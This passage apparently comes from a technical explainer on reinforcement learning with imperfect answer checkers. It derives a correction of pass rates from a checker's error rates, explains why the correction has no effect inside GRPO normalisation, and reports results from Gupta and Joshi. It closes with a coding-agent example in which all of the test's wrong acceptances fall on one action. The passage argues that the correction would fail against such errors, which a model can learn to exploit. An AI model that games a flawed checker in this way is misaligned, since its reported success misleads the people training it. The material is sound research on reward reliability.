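If the checker's error rates are known, a trainer can correct the pass rates instead of the checker. Solving the earlier formula for random errors, with $f$ as the rate of wrong acceptances and $m$ as that of wrong rejections, turns a measured pass rate $\hat p$ into a true success rate of

$$p = \frac{\hat p - f}{1 - f - m}$$

Applying this correction to the rewards has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes $f$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes the denominator. The trainer therefore has to apply the correction after those two steps.

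Gupta and Joshi report results for a version of the correction that needs only $m$, which they estimated by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second model. When a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, accuracy reached 31.2% with this version, compared with 20.4% without the correction. With ordinary checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested it against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

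The coding agent example shows why the correction would fail there. The test accepts about 11% of wrong attempts overall and rejects no correct ones, so the formula lowers A's pass rate from 70% to 66% and C's from 90% to 89%. C stays ahead because the formula uses the same average error rate for every action, while all the test's errors occur on C.
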